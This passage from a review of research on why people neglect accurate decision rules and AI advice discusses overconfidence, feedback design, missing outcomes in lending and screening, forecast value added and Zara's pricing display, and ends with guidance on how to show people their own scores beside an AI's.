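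Most participants departed from the rule and scored lower than they would have by following it every time. According to Liang and colleagues, participants departed from it more when they received feedback during the task. Some had even read a warning that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do much worse. The warning helped somewhat. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) report in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* that people who were told the rule was better than intuition used it more, and were more accurate, than people who were told that the two were equally good or that intuition was better.

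Participants could beat the rule only by luck, because Arkes, Dawes and Christensen had generated the data so that any information outside the rule was random. Each departure from the rule therefore lowered the chance of being right from 70% to 30%. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) report in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* that unpaid participants scored 66% and those who earned about 10 cents a trial scored 63%. These scores imply that unpaid participants departed from the rule for about two of the 20 students, and paid participants for three or four.

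Arkes, Dawes and Christensen suggested that people who see a wrong answer tend to switch strategies, even if their current strategy is the best available. If a rule fails on 6 of 20 students and the students appear in random order, it will fail at least once in the first five for 87% of participants. Participants who get feedback see that failure and may start looking for a better rule, while those without feedback see no error that would prompt them to switch.

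*Effect of Input From a Mechanical Model on Clinical Judgment* (Peterson and Pitz, 1986) found a similar effect with a model that people had even less reason to distrust. Twenty MBA students predicted how many games baseball teams had won, using three statistics about each team. Before each prediction, students saw an estimate from a model of their own earlier predictions. The estimates improved their predictions, but the students still did worse than the model, and outcome feedback moved their predictions further from its estimates. The students can't simply have been rejecting an unfamiliar method, because the model imitated how each of them weighed the statistics.

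Feedback had the opposite effect in a production planning task with 157 people. Davis and Kottemann (1995), in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, showed some participants how their performance compared with what they would have achieved using a decision rule. Those participants rated the rule as more useful, followed it more and made better decisions. A description of the rule's benefits improved performance only among people who didn't get this comparison.

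The kind of feedback may explain the difference. People who see the right answer after each case notice each time the rule fails, whereas people who see a comparison over many cases can tell how much worse they have done by departing from it. But the dot task included a similar comparison, alongside a hint, and it made no reliable difference, so a clear total may not be enough to persuade people.

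### Is overconfidence the reason?

People who think they are right 75% of the time have no obvious reason to consult an adviser that is right 74% of the time. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested whether such people would use an adviser more if they learned their own actual accuracy.

Participants played a new attorney who had to predict whether potential jurors thought terminally ill patients should be allowed to end their lives. The "jurors" were real respondents to a 1993 US survey. Participants saw each person's age, political party, drinking, attendance at religious services and view of premarital sex. They gave a yes/no answer and a confidence rating from 50% to 100%. They could also press a button to see a statistical equation's prediction.

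The equation was correct for 77% of the people whose answers Sieck and Arkes had used to build it, and for 74% of new people. They told participants the 77% figure and warned them that the equation might do slightly worse on new cases. In each of three experiments, participants judged a first block of jurors, with or without feedback, and then 60 more without feedback. The table shows how they did on those 60, with the equation available, grouped by the kind of feedback, if any, they had received in the first block.

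| Feedback in or after the first block | Looked at the equation (without / with feedback) | Correct answers (without / with) | Overconfidence in points (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer after each juror | 43% / 30% | 65% / 65% | 12 / 11 |
| Questions about how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation | 28% / 44% | 67% / 68% | 7 / 7 |
| A graph of their confidence and accuracy | 33% / 38% | 67% / 68% | 7 / 6 |
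| A similar graph, with questions they had to answer from memory | 48% / 68% | 64% / 68% | 10 / 6 |

Outcome feedback had no reliable effect on accuracy, overconfidence or how often people looked at the equation, but it lowered their estimates of their own performance. When Sieck and Arkes asked participants how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation, those who had received feedback said 49% and those who hadn't said 61%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups.

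People can lower their estimate of their overall accuracy without becoming less sure of individual answers. Sieck and Arkes suggest that a striking detail in a single case outweighs what people know about their past accuracy. A participant who sees a very religious juror who never drinks may feel certain about that juror's view of assisted suicide, however accurately they judged the previous hundred jurors.

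The second experiment, with 148 people, tested the two kinds of feedback in the middle rows of the table. Everyone saw the right answers during the first block. The graph alone had no detectable effect, even though it showed results separately for cases where the person agreed and disagreed with the equation. The questions about disagreements, which came after every 40 jurors, led people to look at the equation more in the later block, but didn't reduce their overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes suggest that people may have used the equation more later because the questions had encouraged them to look at it often during the first block, which made it familiar.

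Only the feedback in the last row raised accuracy. In that experiment, 75 students judged 60 jurors before they had heard of any equation. Half of them then saw a graph of their average confidence and percentage correct. These students had to enter both numbers from memory, say whether they were overconfident, and work out how far to adjust their confidence. They could continue only when every answer was correct.

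Following the equation more often accounts for the whole gain. Students who had worked through the graph disagreed with the equation on 13% of jurors, compared with 22% for the other students. When students in this experiment disagreed with the equation, they were right less than a quarter of the time. Nine fewer disagreements per hundred jurors should therefore produce four to five more right answers, and accuracy rose by four points.

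It is less certain that lower confidence caused the change. Both groups were 74% confident on average in the final block, so overconfidence fell because accuracy rose. Sieck and Arkes expected this because seeing the equation's confidence ratings could raise people's ratings again. In a separate check without the equation, the exercise lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1%, but the evidence is modest (*p* = .039 on a one-sided test).

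The exercise also gave students their own percentage correct just before they learned that the equation had been right 77% of the time. Comparing the two numbers directly might have been enough to change their behavior, whether or not they felt less confident. They also did the exercise before seeing the equation, while people in the second experiment had already spent 120 cases getting used to ignoring it. An experiment that varied the timing and the memory questions separately would show which mattered.

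### Correcting people's view of themselves

Feedback on one's own accuracy should have opposite effects on people who overrate themselves and people who underrate themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) examined both groups in an experiment with 249 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions with four options, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They did six questions, then four, then six more, and estimated their score after each set of six. The AI was right on four of the questions in each set of six.

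For some participants, the four questions in the middle were a tutorial. After each one, they saw the correct answer. If they had answered wrong, they also saw an explanation of why their choice was wrong and why the correct answer was right. Other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

People who overestimated their scores relied on the AI less than people who judged themselves accurately. A tutorial made people's self-estimates much more accurate. Afterward, those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and got fewer questions right. Across all participants, the improvements in appropriate reliance and performance were not statistically significant.

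He and colleagues suggest that people who learned they had underrated themselves wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI. This is the danger, described earlier, of raising people's opinion of themselves but not of the AI.

The tutorial also gave people a poor impression of the AI, because its advice was right on only two of the four questions. Someone who judged the AI by those four results had good reason to rely on it less.

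Chance could produce a similar pattern in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose everyone answers two sets of six questions, has a 60% chance of getting each question right, and always guesses that they got four right. The people who overestimate their first score were unlucky, and will average 2.5 right on the first set and 3.6 on the second without having learned anything. The people who underestimate it will fall from 5.2 to 3.6. The changes after a tutorial would have to be larger than these to be evidence that it helped one group and harmed the other.

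*Are You Really Sure?* (2024), by Ma and colleagues, compared three ways of matching people's confidence to their accuracy. They asked some people to consider why the opposite answer might be right, asked others to think of their confidence as a bet, and gave others feedback on how well their confidence had matched their results. In a further experiment, people whose confidence had been corrected performed better with an AI than people without this help, and relied on it more rationally in some respects. Together with the last experiment by Sieck and Arkes, this is the best evidence that overconfidence is one reason people neglect good advice, and that people can reduce it.

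### Showing people the AI's weaknesses

A designer could instead try to change how people view the AI. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten. To teach them when to believe the AI, the study had most participants "debug" it on eight reviews between two sets of ten. They corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence and said whether its advice was right, and after each review they learned how they had done.

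After the debugging, people's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and they relied on the AI less. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they accepted the correction 30% of the time, down from 38%. This last drop was largest among people who had seen the AI's worst cases first, from 43% to 29%.

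The debugging exercise used a biased sample of the AI's work. To give a balanced view of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, He and colleagues chose the eight reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants learned whether the AI was right only on these reviews, so anyone who learned from this feedback would have concluded that the AI was no better than chance.

But participants' beliefs about the AI barely changed. Both before and after the debugging, they thought it had been right on about 6 of 10 reviews, when it had been right on 8. Changes in reliance also didn't differ significantly between the debugging group and a control group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The session took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness may explain some of the drop in accuracy. The experiment is a good reason not to expect much benefit from showing people an AI's failures,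 but it is only weak evidence that doing so causes harm.

Participants also thought that they and the AI together had got about 6.5 of 10 right, which was close to the truth. Their mistake was underrating the AI, and feedback on their own accuracy would not have corrected that.

### Wanting to decide for oneself

People can know how well they and the algorithm perform and still prefer to decide for themselves. Some students in the dot task, for example, may have wanted to get better at it. Deciding without the algorithm could be useful practice for them, even though it looks like poor reliance when the goal is immediate accuracy.

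Other people may like making judgments. Camerer and Hogarth point out that some people enjoy mental effort and are especially likely to volunteer for experiments. If so, laboratory studies may overstate how often people at work would refuse an AI's help with a dull task.

It can be hard to tell enjoyment from overconfidence. In a second task, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of three baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. A rule of picking the player whose team finished highest was right about 75% of the time. People who did badly on a baseball quiz followed the rule more and made more correct choices than people who did well. The knowledgeable group was also more confident, which fits overconfidence, but they probably also enjoy thinking about baseball.

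If people merely enjoyed deciding for themselves, paying them for correct answers should make them follow the rule more. In the honors task, people who were paid followed it less, which suggests that they were trying to win and thought they could. Neumann and colleagues, however, found a slight increase in rule use with payment when people predicted real performance data. Neither effect was large.

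Neumann and colleagues also found that a short educational video on evidence-based decision-making increased people's use of the rule. Many people believe that with experience they can spot when a rule will fail. This is usually false in a noisy task, and people can't learn why from a score. The video made predictions more accurate immediately afterward, but not a month later.

People can also prefer their own judgment to other people's, not only to a machine's. In an experiment in *They don’t Know Better than I do*, 100 online participants judged which way dots were moving. During practice, they learned the correct answers and saw that the majority of a group of other people was always right. For the final decision, they could either watch the dots themselves or see the group's answers, and 68 chose to watch the dots. The proportion was about the same in an earlier experiment without the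 feedback. Those who chose to watch had been more confident during practice, so overconfidence may have played a part here too.

### Looking competent

Some people may avoid an AI's advice because they think using it makes them look less capable. David Almog tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) by hiring 450 remote workers to categorize images with AI recommendations. They could earn a longer contract if an evaluator thought well of them. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less often and performed worse as a result. They feared that heavy reliance would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgment.

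An accuracy display could make this worse if a manager can see it too. A worker who scores 85% by following the AI may worry about looking replaceable, and might accept a score of 80% to be seen using their own judgment. Showing the worker that the AI is better doesn't address that worry.

Professional pride could have a similar effect when nobody is watching. Auditors or physicians may feel that leaving a judgment to an equation is a failure to do their job. Sieck and Arkes describe an accurate aid for diagnosing heart disease that physicians in one emergency room had to use during a study. Once it became optional, they used it for 2.8% of patients. But the aid also took time to use, and the physicians may have thought they could do as well without it, so low use alone doesn't show that pride was the reason.

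### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about what people would do if one feature of the task changed.

| Explanation | What people would do if it were correct |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | predict that they will outscore the AI on the next cases, even when they earn money for an accurate prediction |
| Wish to improve | use the AI more in the last block, once practice has no further value |
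| Enjoyment | make their own judgments on every case, but let the AI's answers count |
| Concern about others' opinions | use the AI more when nobody else can see that they did |

The soldier experiments come close to one of these tests. The students had viewed all the photographs before they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count, so a desire for practice or enjoyment cannot explain why most of those who had learned that the detector was far better still chose their own. Some may have doubted that the detector would do better on the ten trials that counted, and others felt obliged to rely on themselves.

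In a stronger test, researchers would have everyone judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, show them both scores, and ask them to predict both scores on the next 50 cases. Participants would then choose, in private, whose answers should count. Those who predict that they will outscore the AI and choose themselves are overconfident if the AI then outscores them. Those who predict that the AI will score higher but still choose themselves want something other than accuracy, and researchers could measure how much they value it by raising the payment for each right answer.

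## How can feedback be given when the right answer comes late or never?

Experimenters can show people their scores immediately because they choose cases with known answers. At work, the answer may take months to arrive. A borrower can default at any point during a loan, and a cancer that a radiologist missed may be found a year later at another hospital. Some answers never arrive. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a patient sent home as healthy may have no further tests.

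Delay can distort a score even when every answer eventually arrives. Suppose a bank makes 100 two-year loans in January, and 10 of them will default. By July, four have defaulted and none has run its full term. If the bank scores only the loans with a final result, every approval it scores will look like a mistake, and the loan officer or the AI will seem more accurate simply for having recommended more rejections. The bank can avoid this by scoring every loan at the same age, for example by whether the borrower was up to date after six months. Late results are also harder to trace to the decision behind them, as in the naval battle game, and may come from a version of the AI that the bank has since replaced.

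### What a score on approved loans leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 700 of them would repay. A loan officer and an AI both judge every application, and the officer's judgment determines who gets a loan. The officer's errors are independent of the AI's, both among the people who would repay and among those who would default.

| | Right about those who would repay (700) | Right about those who would default (300) | Accuracy |
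|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 490 | 240 | 73% |
| AI | 630 | 210 | 84% |

The officer approves 550 loans, of which 490 are repaid and 60 default, so the officer is right on 89% of them. The AI would have approved 441 of the repaid loans and rejected 42 of the defaults, so it is right on 88%. A display based only on approved loans would show the officer as slightly more accurate, although the AI is 11 points more accurate overall.

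The officer's score rises so much because the record leaves out the 210 applicants the officer mistakenly rejected, 189 of whom the AI would have approved. The officer could raise the score further by approving only the safest applicants. An officer who approved just ten people, all of whom repaid, would score 100% despite turning away 690 good customers.

The bank can still fairly score the officer's decisions to approve loans against the AI's advice. The officer approved 91 such loans, and 49 of the borrowers (54%) repaid. In the field experiment by Wang and colleagues, evaluators improved on the algorithm through approvals of this kind. But the officer also rejected 261 applicants whom the AI would have approved. Of these, 189 (72%) would have repaid, but the bank has no way to observe this.

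To recover the missing results, the bank could approve one in ten of the rejected applicants at random and count each of their results ten times. On average, this would bring the two scores back to 73% and 84%. But the bank would take on about 24 extra defaults, and the corrected scores would be noisy because they depend heavily on 45 people. A hospital could similarly offer follow-up scans to a random sample of patients whose first scan looked clear.

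### How people judge an AI without feedback

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people who never see the right answer judge the AI by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. Its three experiments used the speed-dating task described earlier.

In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 cases on which earlier participants had felt sure of their answers, then 10 on which earlier participants had felt unsure. No one was told the outcomes. Each person worked with one of three AIs. All three were right on 14 of the first 20 cases, but they gave the most common human answer on 8, 14 and 20 of them, respectively. On the last 10 cases, where the AIs were identical, people who had worked with the AI that agreed most switched to its answers more often than people who had worked with the one that agreed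 least, by about half a standard deviation (*p* = .004). They also thought it was more accurate. Switching showed the same trend whether the AI was right or wrong.

Agreement was a poor guide here because most people were confidently wrong on 6 of the first 20 cases. The AI that always gave the common answer made the same six mistakes, so it could not help people correct them. The AI that agreed with people least was right on all six. A typical person who knew when to trust it could have scored 20 out of 20, compared with 14 for someone using the AI that people relied on most.

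Agreement works much better for people who are nearly always right when they feel sure. If a person is right on a share *c* of those cases and the AI on a share *a*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a share

*ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*).

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. A person who is right on 98% of these cases will see it agree with them 88% of the time, which is close to its accuracy. A person who is right on only 70% will see it agree 66% of the time, and may conclude that it is much less accurate than it is. Even the first person learns only how accurate the AI is on cases where they need little help, and Lu and Yin warn that it may do better or worse on the rest.

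In the second experiment, 466 people saw a single accuracy score after the first 20 cases, showing that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People relied on the AI more when the score was higher, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a detectable overall effect. Those who saw 80% relied on the AI slightly more if it had often disagreed with them, though this could be chance (*p* = .166). Lu and Yin suggest that people in this group who had often disagreed with the AI realized they must often have been wrong themselves.

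That inference is sensible but unreliable. If errors are independent and the AI is right 80% of the time, a person it agrees with on half of the cases must be right half the time, and a person it agrees with on 80% of cases must always be right. But in this experiment, Lu and Yin had chosen the cases on which the AI would agree with people, so the most common human answer was right on 70% of cases whichever AI people worked with. People would have needed to see their own scores to learn this.

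The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. If the AI agreed with them mostly on cases they were sure about, they relied on it less when it also contradicted them on such cases. If it agreed with them mostly on cases they were unsure about, contradictions on cases they were sure about made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore ignore this warning sign. The experiment's evidence is weaker because the researchers excluded about a quarter of participants from the analysis to make agreement rates similar across groups.

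### Mixing in test cases with known answers

Real bombs and guns are so rare at airports that security screeners almost never find out whether they would catch one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener flags it, the system immediately reveals that the weapon was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners frequent feedback and lets airports measure screeners' performance.

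*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at airports that hadn't. Becker and colleagues also tested the idea in the laboratory, where people searched for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. Only 10% of ordinary displays contained a target, and people received no feedback on them. In one block, the researchers added 50 test displays that all contained a target.

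In an experiment with 81 people, one letter was the target in 80% of the test displays. Mixing these test displays with ordinary ones raised detection of that letter in the ordinary displays from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. A screener who practices mainly on fictional guns might therefore improve little at finding explosives.

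About half of these people were shown the target's location after each test display, and the others got no feedback. The test displays helped both groups, and the size of the benefit did not differ detectably (*p* = .38). Becker and colleagues conclude that test displays work mainly by making targets seem more common. The feedback group found more targets overall (75% against 68%), but those averages include the block without test displays, so the groups may have differed from the start.

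These experiments did not involve AI. In a human-AI team, test cases would also let a designer score the human and the AI on the same items. The AI must not have seen the test cases during its training, or its score will be too high. The test cases must also include harmless bags, because a screener who flagged every bag would catch every fictional weapon.

Test cases take time away from real work, so scores build up slowly. At five test cases a day, a person would need 36 working days to reach the 180 decisions needed to show a 10-point gap in the earlier example.

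### Training on past cases

A designer can collect a score faster by having people judge a batch of past cases with known answers before they start using the AI. Lu and Yin recommend this to help people learn how accurate they are. People do this without help, so the score measures only their own accuracy, and the designer can run the AI on the same cases and show both scores together. The best evidence that this can work comes from an exercise by Sieck and Arkes, in which students who worked through their own results before seeing an equation made better use of it.

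Past cases can also lack a right answer. A bank's archive contains results only for the loans it made, so a trainee who learns from those results will never see an applicant the bank was wrong to reject.

When nobody ever confirmed a diagnosis, a panel of experts can supply the answer. In the blood-cell experiment described earlier, novices trained on 100 cells, and the correct answer for each was the one all three specialists gave. Feedback based on a panel's answers repeats any mistakes the panel made. It also can't be given for cases on which the specialists disagree, and these may be the cases where a person most wants to know whether to believe the AI.

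### Using the AI's answers in place of the truth

The same experiment tested what people learn when an AI's predictions replace the correct answers as feedback. After the training, participants judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each one. They knew that the AI was about 94% accurate and that they were no longer seeing the true cell type.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* compared three ways of displaying an AI's predictions, with 100 people in each group. The first group saw only whether the AI classified a cell as cancerous. The second saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, and more than 80% of these probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw the AI's original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy justified.

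The small gain in accuracy described earlier did not clearly differ between the three groups. Calibration improved only among the people who saw the cautious probabilities. In the final test, less than 40% of their own estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, down from almost half. They became less certain in general, but showed no sign of having learned which cells deserved more doubt. The general drop in certainty helped these novices because they had been too sure of themselves, but it could worsen the calibration of someone who is already cautious.

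The experiment can't show whether people learn as well from an AI's answers as from the correct ones, because no group kept seeing the correct answers during the second stage.

Scoring people against an AI's answers also can't show whether they or the AI is more accurate, because the AI will always score 100% against itself. It distorts the person's score too. Assuming independent errors on a yes/no question, a person who is right 70% of the time would score about 68% against an AI that is right 94% of the time, which is close to their true accuracy. But a person who is right 95% of the time would score only 77% against an AI that is right 80% of the time. Someone who believed that score would start deferring to a less accurate AI.

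### Checking adjustments to sales forecasts

In sales forecasting, the answer comes late but it comes for every product. Actual sales can show how accurate both the algorithm's forecast and the manager's adjusted one were, whichever one the company used. Many companies make this comparison with a measure called forecast value added, the change in error from one step of the forecasting process to the next. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, gives this example:

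| Forecast | Average error | Value added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Same sales as last period | 50% | |
| Statistical model | 40% | 10 points |
| After a manager's adjustments | 42% | −2 points |

A company has to save the model's forecast before its managers adjust it. *Phorecaster365* (2026) describes a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system that keeps the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts and compares them on the same products and periods. Without that comparison, a company might notice that adjusted forecasts have larger errors and blame the managers, when the managers had adjusted the products that were hardest to predict.

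Even this comparison can mislead if people act on the forecast. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) describes a forecast of low demand that leads a marketing team to work for months on a strategy to raise demand. If the strategy works, the forecast will look wrong, although it may have been a good prediction of demand without the strategy.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. A manager who saw only the average effect of both kinds might stop making either.

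Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, studied how feedback affected managers' adjustments to a model's monthly sales forecasts. The 21 managers worked for a pharmaceutical company in different countries. In September 2007, they attended a session at headquarters where they saw statistics on how they had changed the forecasts and how accurate the results were, and learned more about how the model worked. The researchers compared 8,411 forecasts from before the session with 1,941 from the three months after it.

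| | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of adjustment, as a share of the model's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% | .008 |
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% | < .001 |
| Forecasts adjusted upward | 57.1% | 53.6% | .003 |
| Forecasts that the manager made worse | 50.2% | 48.3% | .069 |
| Manager's average error minus the model's, in units sold | +10 | −70 | .066 |
| The same difference, as a share of sales | +1.8% | +0.2% | .289 |

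The managers clearly changed their behavior, mainly by making fewer small upward adjustments. Upward adjustments of less than 25% fell from 40.4% to 36.6% of forecasts, while those that at least doubled the model's forecast fell from 2.6% to 1.6%. About three-quarters of the managers' forecasts were within 25% of the model's both before and after the session. Legerstee and Franses conclude that accuracy "improved substantially", which is a stronger claim than the last three rows justify. The study also had no comparison group, and the later forecasts all came from the last months of the year, when sales may have been easier or harder to predict. The session combined feedback with training, so either could have produced the changes.

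Companies also report benefits from showing these comparisons, but they give little data. Gilliland, who worked for a company that sells forecasting software, describes a manager at the mattress maker Tempur-Pedic who stopped requiring salespeople to adjust every forecast and challenged them to beat the computer, which he called "the nerd in the corner". They made fewer pointless adjustments, but dropping the requirement could have caused that even without the comparisons.

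### Two changes to a pricing display at Zara

The clothing retailer Zara used an algorithm to recommend price cuts during its clearance sales. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the algorithm raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that managers often overrode it, usually because they wanted to clear their stock sooner. In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61% of the algorithm's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in franchises.

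In 2011, Zara began showing managers their clearance revenue so far, as a percentage of what their initial stock would have brought in at full price. In 2012, it added their own figure for the same week of the previous year.

The revenue figure alone had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the algorithm. After Zara added the previous year's figure, franchise managers' reliance on the algorithm rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of company-owned shops. It rose by 15 points among the quarter of managers who had relied on the algorithm least and fell by 5 points among the quarter who had relied on it most.

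Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers couldn't interpret the revenue figure until they had something to compare it with. Their explanation is plausible, but Zara gave both kinds of manager the new display at the same time, and the franchises may have been catching up for other reasons. Managers with unusually high or low reliance would also tend to move toward the average by chance. Revenue was higher by winter 2013, but the display's contribution is hard to judge without a comparison group.

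Zara's managers never saw how their overrides performed compared with the algorithm's prices. Zara could not have measured this directly, because once a manager cuts a price, nobody can observe what would have sold at the recommended price. In this respect, pricing is more like lending than sales forecasting. A company could estimate the unobserved sales by randomly assigning some products to the algorithm's price and others to the manager's.

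### What a designer can specify

A display should score the person's first judgment and the AI's recommendation on the same cases. Lu and Yin's participants saw only the AI's score and had to guess their own. At Zara, showing managers a figure for their own performance had no clear effect until a comparison appeared beside it. When only one party's choice produces a result, the designer needs test cases, past cases or a random sample to compare the two fairly.

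Scores should be separate for kinds of decision that are likely to differ in accuracy. A forecaster could see one score for upward adjustments and another for downward ones, since Fildes and colleagues found that these tend to have opposite effects. A lender could report approvals against the AI's advice separately and state that it has no results for rejections. Scores on test cases should be split in the same way, because the gains in the letter search were largest for the target that appeared most often in the test cases.

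A score should cover more decisions when the gap that matters is smaller. In the earlier example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 70%, the 95% range for the gap is roughly −19 to +39 points after 20 cases and about 0 to 20 points after 180. A forecaster with 100 products could have 180 results within two months. But sales errors vary so much that the improvement in the pharmaceutical study was still uncertain after nearly 2,000 forecasts. Loans should enter the score only when they reach a fixed age, so that early defaults don't dominate it.

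The display should give that range in words people can use, such as "The AI is probably ahead, but the two of you could be equally accurate." Lu and Yin's participants changed how much they relied on the AI after seeing a score from only 20 cases, and the screen didn't show how far such a score can vary by chance. Lu and Yin recommend telling people how uncertain an estimate of an AI's performance is, and Gilliland warns that small differences may be due to chance. Neither tested whether showing people the uncertainty leads to better decisions.
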